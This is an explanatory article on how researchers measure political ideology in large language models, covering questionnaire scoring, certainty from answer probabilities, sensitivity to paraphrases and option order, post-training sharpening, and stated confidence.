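# Measuring political ideology in large language models: certainty, consistency across paraphrases, and sensitivity to personas

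## How language models are given political questionnaires, and why one score is not enough

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Since late 2022, researchers have been giving them political questionnaires that people fill in about themselves, and reporting the results as positions on a scale from left to right or from libertarian to authoritarian. They worry that a model that favours one side might sway people who consult chatbots on political matters.

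A model's position on a political scale omits other properties of its answers. The model may have chosen them with near certainty or almost at random. They may stay the same or change when the questions are reworded. Telling the model to answer as a socialist or a conservative may move its score across the whole scale or barely change it. Two models with the same score can differ in all these ways, so each property needs its own measurement.

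### From a statement to a score

Language models work on tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a digit. Given some text to start from (the prompt), the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the person running the model chooses. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, a step called sampling, then adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token. Because of sampling, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

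Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable token. If four possible answer tokens have logits of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the leading token has a probability of 64 percent at a temperature of 1, 86 percent at 0.5 and 46 percent at 2. Changing the temperature does not change the ranking of the tokens. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token. Repeated runs can still differ, but they mostly agree. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) put political questions to 43 models at temperature zero and found a median agreement between repeated runs above 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement.

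Other settings limit sampling to the few most probable tokens or track several candidate continuations at once. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) varied these settings and the temperature on small open models. The scores barely changed, with one exception in one model. Changing the prompt's wording had a much stronger effect.

To give a language model a questionnaire statement, researchers put it in a prompt. According to *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024), the usual prompt contains a question asking for an opinion and the statement itself, such as "the rich are too highly taxed". It often includes a list of answer options, and often a forced choice, which is an instruction to pick one of the listed answers. Ten of the twelve earlier papers the study reviewed used a forced choice.

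Researchers can turn the model's output into a score in two ways. One is to let the model write its answer and search the text for one of the options. Because of random sampling, the answer can vary between runs, so careful researchers repeat the question. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, ran each questionnaire ten times per model at a temperature of 0.7.

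The other method calculates a score without having the model write an answer. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, read the logits of the four answer tokens at the point where the answer would begin and apply softmax to those four alone. This yields an answer probability for each option. Multiplying each probability by the option's score and adding the results gives an expected score that is free of random sampling variation. The method needs access to the logits, and rescaling over four tokens discards any probability the model gave to other tokens, such as the opening words of a refusal.

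### The Political Compass Test

Most of the early results come from the Political Compass Test, a website online since 2001. It has 62 propositions on the economy, personal values, wider society, religion, sex, and one's country and the world. Respondents answer each on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The test gives two scores between −10 and +10, an economic one that runs from left to right and a social one that runs from libertarian to authoritarian, so two negative scores mean libertarian left.

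The site does not publish its scoring rule. Debevc and colleagues reconstructed it by submitting 372 random sets of answers and fitting a linear model to the resulting coordinates. On 50 sets held out from the fitting, the reconstruction differed from the official score by about 0.003 points. The reconstruction assigns 18 propositions to the economic axis and 43 to the social axis. One other proposition, about restricting the power of "predator multinationals" to create monopolies, has no weight. The researchers checked this by hand on the site, and the coordinates did not change whichever option they chose. An earlier reconstruction by Gurgurov and colleagues counted 17 economic and 45 social items.

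Because there are fewer economic items than social ones, each economic item has more weight. Changing an answer from one extreme option to the other moves the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average for an economic item, and the social coordinate by 0.47 points for a social item. Multiplied by the number of items, these shifts total about 20 points on each axis, the full width of the scale. The heavier weights also make the economic coordinate noisier. If someone answered at random, it would have a standard deviation of about 2 points, compared with about 1.2 for the social coordinate, so a single random run could easily look mildly left-wing or right-wing.

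### Voting advice questionnaires and parliamentary votes

A voting advice questionnaire asks for positions on concrete policies and compares them with the positions of real parties. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat is run by bpb, the federal agency for civic education. According to bpb's *Wie funktioniert der Wahl-O-Mat?*, users respond to 38 statements by agreeing, disagreeing, staying neutral or skipping, and the parties answer the same statements themselves. Users can also give a statement double weight, according to bpb's *Rechenmodell* (2022).

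Scoring keys differ from one tool to the next. The European tool euandi turns five options into 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 and averages the distance to each party over 35 statements, as set out in EUI's *Calculating the nearest political party*. Switzerland's Smartvote drops the neutral option and scores its four answers 100, 75, 25 and 0. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, used it to compare 66 models with 184 members of the Swiss parliament, by this formula:

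$$\text{Agreement} = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{mean of }(a_{\text{model}} - a_{\text{party}})^2}{100^2}\right)$$

In Smartvote's scoring key, "yes" and "rather yes" differ by 25 points, while "rather yes" and "rather no" differ by 50, which counts four times as much once squared. Scoring Smartvote this way therefore penalises a change of side more heavily than a change of intensity.

These tools appeal to researchers because the parties' own answers determine which answers count as left-wing, so nobody has to decide in advance. Ceron, Falk and colleagues make this case in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (2024), for which they collected 239 statements from seven European countries. However, experts still choose the statements, and a typical questionnaire has only a few dozen.

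Recorded parliamentary votes avoid both limits. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) gave language models every motion put to a vote in a given period (2,701 in the Netherlands, 10,584 in Norway and 2,480 in Spain). They cut each motion down to the clauses that propose action, since the preamble often argues for the motion, and told the models to answer only "for" or "against", or to abstain if they wished in the Spanish set. A vote in favour counts as 1, a vote against as −1 and an abstention as 0. To turn votes into a position, they fitted a statistical model that uses each party's votes to predict how political scientists rate it, then applied it to the language models' votes, which placed the models on the centre-left.

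Aldahoul and colleagues used a similar method with 1,221 votes in the United States Congress. But parties also vote for tactical reasons and to honour coalition deals, and a model shown only the motion has no such reasons. Its agreement with a party's votes is therefore an imperfect measure of its agreement with the party's views.

### The libertarian-left result

The researcher David Rozado published the first Compass result for ChatGPT within days of its release on 30 November 2022, in a blog post that UnHerd (2022) dates to 5 December. In his Reason article, *Where Does ChatGPT Fall on the Political Compass?*, Rozado reported that four quizzes all classed ChatGPT's answers as left-leaning. Marginal Revolution's *What are the politics of ChatGPT?* (2022) described his Compass result as a mix of left-leaning and libertarian.

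The first academic paper followed in January 2023, from Hartmann and colleagues in Munich and Hamburg. They used 630 statements from two voting advice questionnaires and the Compass, The Decoder reported, and concluded that ChatGPT had a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation", as quoted by Brookings. Barmettler credits Liu and colleagues with first finding any left lean in a language model, in a 2022 study of the older GPT-2.

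The result has held up on newer systems. Sakhawat and colleagues found 96.3 percent of their models in the libertarian-left quadrant. Debevc and colleagues found that the larger models in two open families, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, fell on the same side. But the smallest models they tested in those families scored close to the centre of the Compass, and it is not obvious what such a score means.

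### Four models that all score zero

Political scientists face this problem with voters. A voter who looks moderate on average may hold moderate opinions, no opinions, or strong opinions that cancel out. Aldahoul and colleagues note that scholars still dispute which type is most common. With language models, the layout of the question can also affect the answers.

Four hypothetical models all score (0, 0) on the Compass. The mild model picks "agree" and "disagree", favouring left and right about equally. The cancelling model picks only the "strongly" options, also favouring left and right about equally. The guessing model gives each option a probability of 25 percent. The first-option model always picks the first option listed, and the researcher averages its scores over runs with the list in both orders. The table shows what each measurement would return for these models. Extremeness is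 how often a model picks the outer ("strongly") options, whichever side they favour.

| Model | Certainty at one fixed prompt | Paraphrase coherence | Movement under a persona | Extremeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | can be high | high | possible | 0 |
| Cancelling | can be high | high | possible | 1 |
| Guessing | lowest possible | chance level | none | 0.5 |
| First-option | high | perfect on paraphrases, fails every reversal | none | 1 |

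Measuring certainty identifies the guessing model. The usual measure is response entropy, which captures how widely the probability is spread over the options for one fixed prompt. With four options, it runs from 0 bits, when one option has all the probability, to 2 bits, when all four are equally likely. The guessing model scores 2. The mild model can score close to 0, because a model can put 95 percent of its probability on plain "agree". The first-option model also scores 0, provided the researcher computes entropy before averaging the two orders. If the researcher pools the orders first, the probability is split evenly between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree", which gives an entropy of 1 bit even though the model put all its probability on one option for each prompt.

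Paraphrase coherence means taking the same side when a question is reworded and the opposite side when its meaning is reversed. The guessing model has a one-in-four chance of passing both a paraphrase and a reversal. As long as the options stay in the same order, the first-option model gives the same answer to every paraphrase, so it would look perfectly reliable in a study that used only paraphrases. It fails on reversals because it also gives that answer to the opposite statement.

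A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a person with given traits or political views. It cannot shift the answers of the guessing model or the first-option model, since neither responds to content. If a model's answers do shift toward the persona, the model was using the content. If they don't shift, the result is ambiguous, because it could come from a model with firm answers or from one that ignores the questions.

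None of these measurements distinguishes the model with mild views from the one whose strong left-wing and right-wing answers cancel out. To tell them apart, we need to measure how extreme the answers are or break the score down by topic, and we need a test that records how strongly the model agrees or disagrees. If the only answers are "for" and "against", as in parliamentary votes, the two models cannot be distinguished.

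Real models come close to three of the four. Aldahoul and colleagues found that Mistral Large gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. They also tested the untuned version of Mistral Nemo, which answered "support" to every item when that option came first and "oppose" to every item when the order was switched. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model that Debevc and colleagues examined, favoured each political side in half of its answers under every persona they tried. The layout of the options probably drove at least part of Gemma's behaviour, because it chose the outer options about 80 percent of the time, while a model guessing evenly would choose them half the time.

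### When the order is not averaged

Without the averaging, a model that always picks the first option, whatever the proposition, no longer scores zero. Debevc and colleagues calculate that when "strongly disagree" is listed first, such a model scores about (0.0, +4.36), which is economically centrist and well into authoritarian territory.

They attribute this to the larger number of social items, but judging from their figures, a more direct cause seems to be that the social items are unbalanced. On the economic axis, agreeing counts as left-wing for half of the 18 items and right-wing for the other half, so giving the same answer to every item cancels out. The 43 social items split 12 to 31, which leaves 19 with nothing to offset them. Each of those 19 is worth a little under a quarter of a point from the middle of its range, for a total of about 4.5 points.

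Averaging over both orders removes this artefact. It does not correct for yes-saying, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, or for the opposite tendency to answer No, because a yes-saying model picks "agree" wherever it appears among the options, and a no-saying model does the same with "disagree". Barmettler also put 48 real Swiss referenda to a group of leading models, and two of them voted No on nearly everything. Grok rejected 91 percent of the proposals where a Yes was progressive and 94 percent of those where a Yes was conservative. Barmettler interprets this as aversion to change. That may be right, but a preference for answering No would produce the same figures. Only rewording the proposals so that a Yes keeps the existing law could distinguish the two explanations.

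### From "the model answered X" to "the model leans X"

The step from an answer to a leaning rests on several premises, and each can fail by itself.

1. The recorded answer is the model's usual answer to that prompt. One run at a temperature above zero cannot establish this. Eight of the twelve papers that Röttger and colleagues reviewed did not report their settings, and six of those very likely ran each prompt once with sampling switched on.
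2. The content of the statement produced the answer, and not the order of the options or a habit of saying yes or no.
3. The answer does not depend on one particular wording.
4. The model would have taken a side without a forced choice. If a model stays neutral until someone makes it choose, Röttger and colleagues argue, the side it then picks is poor evidence about the model.
5. The scoring key gives the answer its correct political meaning. Sakhawat and colleagues found that the Compass's social axis, applied to models, had almost no correlation (0.03) with another test's measure of attitudes to authority, and a strong one (0.72) with its measure of cultural progressivism. "Libertarian" may be the wrong word for what the models have in common. The zero point is arbitrary too, since nothing ties it to the average citizen of any country.
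6. The pattern carries over to other settings. In Barmettler's study, eight leading models agreed most with left-wing parties on the Smartvote questionnaire, but on the referenda most of them agreed most with parties of the centre and centre-right. The switch from four answer options to two explains some of the drop in agreement, though not the change of direction.

The consequences of a failure depend on where it occurs. If chance, layout or wording produced the answer, there is no stance to interpret. If the scoring key is faulty, the stance is real but mislabeled. If the pattern does not carry over, the result still supports a narrower claim about this model on this instrument under this kind of prompt. Röttger and colleagues recommend making only such local claims. Aldahoul and colleagues similarly define a model's ideology as a pattern of expressed positions and tie each estimate to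 the role they assigned. Their results support specifying the role, since the same set of models looked moderate on partisan issues when they voted as members of Congress and well to the left when they answered as ordinary voters.

To say that a model "leans left" is to make a claim about many statements, so one answer can't establish it, even when every premise holds for that answer. Ceron and colleagues therefore distinguish political bias from political worldview, which the literature tends to conflate. A model has a political bias if it takes a reliable stance on a particular policy, meaning that the stance stays the same however the prompt is phrased. It has a political worldview if its stances are also consistent with one another, either within a broad policy area or in leaning left or right across areas.

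They kept only the statements on which a model's answers stayed consistent under rewording, reversal and reordering, and then looked at what those answers had in common. The models, from about 2023, gave left-leaning answers on environmental protection, the welfare state and a liberal society. They gave right-leaning answers on law and order, and showed no consistent leaning on migration and foreign policy. By this definition, the models had several political biases but no left-wing worldview across the full range of policies. A single average would still place them left of centre and would not show their right-leaning answers on law and order.

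## Certainty read from the model's answer probabilities

A model's answer probabilities show whether it gave "agree" a probability of 51 percent or 99 percent, a difference that is lost when a researcher records only the chosen option.

### From logits to certainty

Applying softmax to the permitted answer tokens alone gives the answer probabilities in a single pass, provided the prompt ends where the answer is due, for example after the word "Answer:". If option $i$ has probability $p_i$ and score $s_i$, the expected score $\mu$, the variance $\sigma^2$ and the response entropy $H$ are:

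$$\mu = \sum_i p_i s_i \qquad \sigma^2 = \sum_i p_i (s_i - \mu)^2 \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Suppose a model gives "strongly disagree" a probability of 0.05, "disagree" 0.15, "agree" 0.60 and "strongly agree" 0.20, and the options score −2, −1, +1 and +2. The expected score is −0.10 − 0.15 + 0.60 + 0.40 = 0.75. The variance is about 1.19, and the entropy is about 1.53 bits out of a maximum of 2. The combined probability of "agree" and "strongly agree" is 0.80.

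This model would take the same side four times out of five, even though its entropy of 1.53 bits looks close to guessing. Uncertainty about the side (0.80 against 0.20) contributes 0.72 bits, and uncertainty about whether to choose the plain or the "strongly" version contributes the other 0.81. Only the first part matters for a question about political direction, so it makes sense to report it separately.

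Two models can also have the same entropy but different variances. A model split evenly between "agree" and "strongly agree" has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does a model split evenly between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree". The variance is 0.25 in the first case and 4 in the second, because only variance depends on how far apart the options are. Debevc and colleagues call a variance of this kind "response entropy" and propagate it through the Compass's scoring weights, so their figures are in compass points, not bits.

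Results can change considerably depending on which token researchers read for each answer. Most models have separate tokens for "A" and for "A" with a space in front of it, and researchers have not settled on which to use. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two on multiple-choice knowledge tests, where the choice changed accuracy by up to 11 percent and changed which model ranked first. The paper recommends the token that includes the space. Another solution is to add up the probabilities of the variants, as Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) did with "yes", "Yes" and "YES" in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*.

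### Certainty in parliamentary votes

Chen and colleagues measured certainty on the 15,765 Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish motions in their benchmark. They tested eight general models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Falcon 3 7B, Gemma 2 9B and DeepSeek 7B. They also tested a Norwegian model, NorskGPT, on the Norwegian motions and a Spanish model, Águila 7B, on the Spanish ones. The general models date from 2023 and 2024, so they were already old when the study appeared in January 2026.

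Their certainty measure compares the probability of "for", $P_+$, with that of "against", $P_-$:

$$P_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\max(P_+, P_-)}{P_+ + P_-} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-|z_+ - z_-|}}$$

Certainty runs from 0.5, when the two words are equally likely, to 1. The right-hand form, which follows from the definition of softmax, shows that certainty depends only on the gap between the two logits. A gap of 2.2 gives 0.90 and a gap of 4.6 gives 0.99. The measure has no term for abstention, although the Spanish prompts allowed it.

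The two GPT models were the most certain in all three countries, with certainty close to 1 on nearly all their votes. Llama 3 8B was moderately certain. Llama 2 7B was much less certain, especially on the Dutch and Spanish motions, and Falcon, DeepSeek and Mistral also had lower and more widely scattered values. The Norwegian and Spanish models were somewhat more certain on their own country's motions, but still less certain than the GPT models.

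Chen and colleagues take the GPT results as a sign of "strong and stable ideological commitments", and note that the more certain models are closer together on their political map while the less certain ones scatter. But a model whose votes are partly random would scatter whatever its politics. High certainty could also come from at least three other things: training that sharpens all of a model's answers, a tendency to favour one label, and a formula that leaves out some of the probability.

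### Sharpening by post-training

Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text, which produces a base model. They then post-train it to follow instructions and hold conversations. If post-training doubled every logit, a gap of 2.2 would become 4.4 and certainty would rise from 0.90 to 0.99, even though no votes would change. A model with a weak lean would then appear to have a strong one.

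Something similar happens on tasks unrelated to politics. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent of the time. It answered A in all 200 calls. On some of their tasks, the gap between the two leading logits exceeded 14, which the formula above would convert to a certainty of more than 0.999999, though such a score would not be evidence that the model is committed to its answer.

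To find out where the sharpening comes from, Jang and colleagues measured how far the answers of OLMo 2, an open model, departed from the requested proportions at successive stages of training, on a scale from 0 (perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). The distance was 0.24 for the base model and rose to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 over three post-training stages. With Qwen 2.5, another open model, they added increasing amounts of the changes made by instruction training to the base model, and the average probability of the top answer rose from 0.59 to 0.95. A version of Qwen with trillions of extra training tokens but no instruction training showed no such sharpening.

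The same concentration appears on opinion questions. When Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o each pairing of a persona and a survey question 50 times, it returned the same answer every time for 57 percent of the pairs. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), a chat model rated political subjects with a single number and put over 95 percent of its probability on one value for eight of nine questions. When asked to justify its ratings, the model tended to begin by disclaiming any personal opinions. Further training on sports-team preferences spread out its political answers, in some cases without changing the most likely answer. The training undoing sharpening seems a more likely explanation than it weakening a political commitment, because it is hard to see how training on sports could weaken a commitment without changing the position.

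Training on survey data has a similar effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) trained four models on people's answers to three opinion surveys. Before training, the diversity of the models' answers varied by model and survey. After roughly 3,000 examples, the typical diversity was within 10 percent of the human level for every model on every survey.

When questions have correct answers, researchers can check whether a model's certainty is justified. *Mind the Gap* reports the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy, in percentage points. For Gemma 3 4B, the difference was 1.7 in the base version and 20.4 after instruction training. For Mistral 7B, it rose from 0.5 to 12.0. Researchers can't run this check on political questions, which have no answer key, but the results on knowledge tests are a reason not to take a post-trained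 model's probability of 0.99 at face value.

The problem persists in newer models. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) examines the first word of answers to mathematics problems, usually an opener such as "First" or "Let". Gemma 4 31B put nearly all its probability on one opener after post-training, while its base version spread it more widely. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the choice of opener hardly affected accuracy. The top-ranked opener was about 50,000 times as probable as the twentieth-ranked, but answers that began with it were correct 87.7 percent of the time, against 85.4 percent for the twentieth. Debevc and colleagues suspect that post-training also made the Gemma 3 models overconfident on the Compass, because the models' results barely change as the temperature falls.

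Sharpening cannot fully explain high certainty, though, because it strengthens an existing lean and cannot reverse one. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of seven models by asking which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a dispute. The base version of Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China, with log-odds of −0.15. Sharpening would have pushed that figure further below zero, but the post-trained version was at +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. So post-training can also reverse a model's lean, and some high certainty may come from a lean that developers trained into the model, deliberately or not. Comparing a model with its base version is one way to distinguish a trained-in lean from a sharpened one. This is not possible for the GPT models in the parliamentary study, because OpenAI has not released their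 base versions.

### A habit of favouring one label

A model that always answers "no" can score as perfectly certain without having any political ideology. Haller and colleagues found something close to this when they showed models 60 answers that a Swiss member of parliament had given to a questionnaire, then asked for that politician's answer to one more question. The base version of OLMo 7B predicted "no" in all 1,222 cases and gave "yes" an average probability of 0.0 percent, so the parliamentary formula would give it a certainty of about 1. Instruction training changed only 66 of the 1,222 answers to "yes".

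The habit is not limited to small or old models, since two models in Barmettler's study voted No on almost every Swiss referendum. In a parliamentary benchmark, it can be mistaken for ideology. A model that votes "for" on nearly everything will agree most with the parties that support the most motions, and if those parties are on the left, the model will score as left-wing. Publishing each model's share of "for" votes next to its certainty would reveal the simplest cases.

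Chen and colleagues ran two further tests that bear on the question. In the first, they reworded the voting instruction for the Dutch and Norwegian motions. They added detail, reversed the order of the two labels, or replaced "for" and "against" with pairs such as "support" and "oppose". For each model they counted the motions on which at least one variant changed the vote:

$$\text{PBI}_{\text{abs}} = \frac{N_{\text{flipped}}}{N_{\text{total}}} \qquad \text{PBI}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{N_{\text{flipped}}(s)}{N_s}$$

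The first index divides by the total number of motions. The second is calculated for one stance $s$ at a time and divides by the number of times the model gave that stance, since a model that mostly votes "for" will have most of its changes among those votes. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini rarely changed a vote. Mistral, Falcon and Llama 2 changed the most, though all models' overall political positions stayed nearly the same.

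This result favours commitment over sharpening. Sharpening multiplies all the logits by the same factor, which never changes which of two answers comes out ahead, so it cannot make votes more stable under rewording. But a label habit would also produce stable votes. The variants changed the instruction but not the motion, so a model that approves of everything would keep approving. The researchers note that models with a strong tendency toward one stance changed it less often.

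The second test added a party's name to the instruction ("the following motion from" a given party) and kept the motion the same. With "for" counted as 1 and "against" as 0, the party effect is the average change in the vote, in percentage points:

$$\text{EBI}(x) = \frac{100}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( R(x, i) - R(-, i) \right)$$

Here $R(x,i)$ is the vote on motion $i$ when the prompt attributes it to party $x$, and $R(-,i)$ is the vote when the prompt names no party. For most models, support fell when motions were attributed to right-wing parties, including the Dutch PVV, the Norwegian Progress Party and Spain's Vox. The drop was large for GPT-4o mini in all three countries. Increases in support were smaller and less closely related to ideology. Llama 2 7B's support, for instance, rose for motions attributed to every Spanish party. Because losses and gains cancel in the average, the index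 understates how many votes changed.

GPT-4o mini was therefore almost completely certain of its votes, yet it changed many of them when only a name was different, so its certainty did not amount to a firm judgement of the policy. The changes could reflect an aversion to right-wing parties, which would itself be an ideological commitment, and a pattern this regular is hard to explain as a habit of responding to labels. But the certainty score cannot distinguish a commitment about parties from one about policies.

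### Probability outside the permitted answers

Suppose "for" has a probability of 0.72 and "against" 0.08. The formula gives 0.72/0.80 = 0.90, although a fifth of the probability lies on other tokens, which may begin a refusal or a more qualified answer. The entropy is 1.10 bits if those tokens are counted as a third category and 0.47 bits if they are left out.

The share of probability that falls outside the permitted answers varies widely between models. Bladon and Bent added up the probability of the two permitted answers before rescaling. The sum was at least 0.97 for eleven of their fourteen models, though two of the eleven reached that level only because the researchers had first inserted the character with which the model usually began its replies. In English, the sum was 0.55 for the post-trained Llama 3 and 0.09 for the post-trained Mistral, so a rescaled score for Mistral would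 be based on less than a tenth of the distribution. Mistral's sum rose to about 0.6 in French and Chinese, so comparing its certainty across languages would partly measure differences in how likely it was to answer in the required format.

Chen and colleagues checked for this by looking at what the models wrote. Almost every output was a valid vote, apart from 14.92 percent of Mistral's answers to the Dutch motions. But they ran the models at temperature zero, so the model in the example above would write "for" every time and pass the check, even with a fifth of its probability on outputs other than the two votes. Reporting the unrescaled sum $P_+ + P_-$ alongside the certainty score would show how much probability the model gave to the two votes.

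### The first token and the written answer

All these measures treat the first token as the answer. A chat model may instead begin with "Sure" or an explanation, then choose an option other than the one with the highest first-token probability.

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the option indicated by a model's first token differs from the one chosen in its written answer. Six chat models answered 414 Pew Research Center questions on public issues, each ten times with the options shuffled. A separate classifier, 99 percent accurate on hand-labelled answers, identified the option chosen in the text. The first token and the text disagreed in 66.2 percent of cases for Llama 2 7B and 13.3 percent for Llama 2 70B. Many of the mismatches were refusals, which are counted as opinions when the softmax is restricted to the answer options, but a considerable share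 were not.

Stricter instructions, such as telling the model to start with a single letter, reduced the mismatch between first-token and written answers for most models. Showing an example of the format usually left a larger mismatch than the strictest instruction did. When the example ended in "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B chose C about 85 percent of the time by the first-token method, while its written answers were spread more evenly. In five of the six models, written answers also changed less than first-token answers when the options were reordered. *Look at the Text* (2024) confirmed that written answers are more stable and found that this advantage disappears where the first token already matches the text.

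Those models date from 2023 and early 2024, and larger models already did better then. In later models, the first token was still a weak guide. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch et al., 2025) compared eight ways of getting survey answers from ten open models, using political surveys from the United States and Germany. The researchers changed the format and order of the options and measured whether the answers agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In models of 32 to 70 billion parameters, first-token probabilities scored 0.27. Having the model write freely and then classify its own text scored 0.76, and using software that let it write only valid options scored 0.74. The researchers advise against using token probabilities to simulate survey respondents, which is a different purpose from measuring a model's certainty. But a certainty score that changes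 with the layout of the options is of limited use for either purpose.

As a compromise, researchers can let the model write its answer before they read the probabilities. Debevc and colleagues did this on the Compass by adding a phrase such as "Final answer key:" to the finished text. The text and the resulting option agreed in 95.0 percent of cases where both were clear, but in only 75.3 percent for the smallest Gemma. Writing the answer first may also change the model's position. Ordinary chat answers were 0.65 points further left and 0.72 points more libertarian than direct scoring, but with only 12 matching prompts per model, the uncertainty range included zero.

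Reading the probabilities late changes what they measure. Once the model has written "I firmly agree", the probability of the option "agree" will be close to 1, because the text has already decided the matter. The model's uncertainty now lies in which text it writes. To recover the overall probability of an answer $a$, one has to average over the possible texts $r$:

$$P(a) = \sum_r P(r)\, P(a \mid r)$$

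When a model reasons in writing before it answers, a single run is not enough to measure its certainty. If eight of ten reasoning texts lead to "agree" with a probability of 0.99 and the other two lead to "disagree" with the same probability, each run looks almost certain, but the overall probability of agreeing is about 0.79.

### When the provider hides the probabilities

Companies that offer models through an API, an interface for other programs, decide how much of the output distribution to reveal. In 2025, according to Ahnert and colleagues, OpenAI returned only the 20 most probable tokens. When a model is very certain, the less probable answer option may not be on that list. Its exact probability is then unknown, but it cannot exceed that of the twentieth token. This limit is often sufficient to show that the model's certainty is above some value.

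Some services return only the probability of the token the model produced. Haller and colleagues faced this limit with Llama 3.1 405B, so they submitted the same prompt several times, forcing a different completion each time ("yes", then "no"), and recorded the probability of each.

If a provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, researchers can ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) notes that for single-token answers, token probabilities approximate the frequencies from repeated identical queries, so the counts can be used instead. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) queried GPT-4o mini 20 times for each of 1,680 combinations of question and demographic group, for a total of 33,600 calls. Twenty calls give only a rough estimate.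 If the true probability of agreeing is 0.80, the estimate has a standard error of 9 percentage points. Counting is even less informative at high probabilities, where the GPT models fall. A model with a probability of 0.90 gives twenty identical answers about one time in eight, so that result does not reliably distinguish it from a model with a probability of 0.99.

Asking the model for the whole distribution takes only one call. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o estimate how Americans would answer 100 survey questions, and its error was 0.22, compared with 0.46 for adding up answers from 100 personas. However, this method gives the model's estimate of a population's answers, not the probabilities behind its own choice.

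## Certainty the model states, and certainty inferred from repeated questioning

Researchers who cannot see a model's token probabilities can ask the model how sure it is. The reply is easy to collect but hard to interpret, because "80 percent" can mean several things when applied to a political statement.

### What a stated 80 percent could mean

If a model agrees with the Compass statement "Protectionism is sometimes necessary in trade" and adds that it is 80 percent confident, the number could mean at least four things. For each meaning, the table gives a question that would elicit it directly and the evidence one could use to check the reply.

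| Meaning | A question that asks for it | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that a factual claim is true | How likely is it that these tariffs raised employment in the steel industry? | The facts, over many such claims |
| Strength of approval | How strongly do you support protectionism, from 0 to 100? | Only the model's other answers |
| Prediction of the model's own next answer | If you received this question 100 times, how often would you agree? | Repeated sampling |
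| Estimate of how many people agree | What percentage of adults in this country agree? | A survey of that population |

The usual test of a stated probability is calibration. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, define a model as calibrated if the answers it gives with 45 percent confidence are correct 45 percent of the time. This test works for political facts. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) tested models on facts such as the German party AfD's support for border controls. Each model answered two questions about each fact, one whose correct answer was yes and one whose correct answer was no, three times each. If at most one of the six answers was correct, the study recorded a false belief.

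Questions of opinion have no correct answer, so ordinary calibration does not apply. A model that supports protectionism "at 80 percent" is neither overconfident nor underconfident. At most, its answers can conflict with one another, for example if it reports 95 percent support and then picks "agree" over "strongly agree".

A model's prediction of its own next answer can be tested even when the question asks for an opinion, because the researcher can ask the question repeatedly and count the answers. Of the four, only this prediction measures certainty in the same sense as an answer probability. Estimates of public opinion can also be checked against outside data. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* compared GPT-4o mini's output with a large American survey on 84 policy questions, and found that the demographic group and the question together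 roughly predicted how closely the output would match the survey.

The question "How confident are you in your answer?" doesn't specify which of these meanings is intended. Prompts written for factual questions often add a definition. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) told models that confidence indicates "how likely you think your answer is true". That definition doesn't help with a statement such as "Land shouldn't be a commodity to be bought and sold".

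### Ways of asking

The simplest way to measure a model's certainty is to ask for a number, either with the answer or afterwards. The format of the request affects the result, even for factual questions. Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, asked for a score from 0 to 100 and, separately, for fair betting odds on the same answers. On a set of questions about causes, GPT-4o gave a score of 95 or more to 40 percent of its answers, but offered even odds, which imply a probability of 50 percent, on 55 percent of its answers.

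A verbal scale replaces the number with ordered phrases. In *Confidence Under the Hood*, Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024) used six phrases, scored from "very certain" (1.0) through "moderately certain" (0.6) to "very uncertain" (0). They also told the model that the answer came from another model, to reduce any bias toward its own output. Converting phrases to scores is the weak point of this method. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17 to 89 percent. People also hedge out of politeness, so a model trained on human text may hedge for reasons unrelated to uncertainty.

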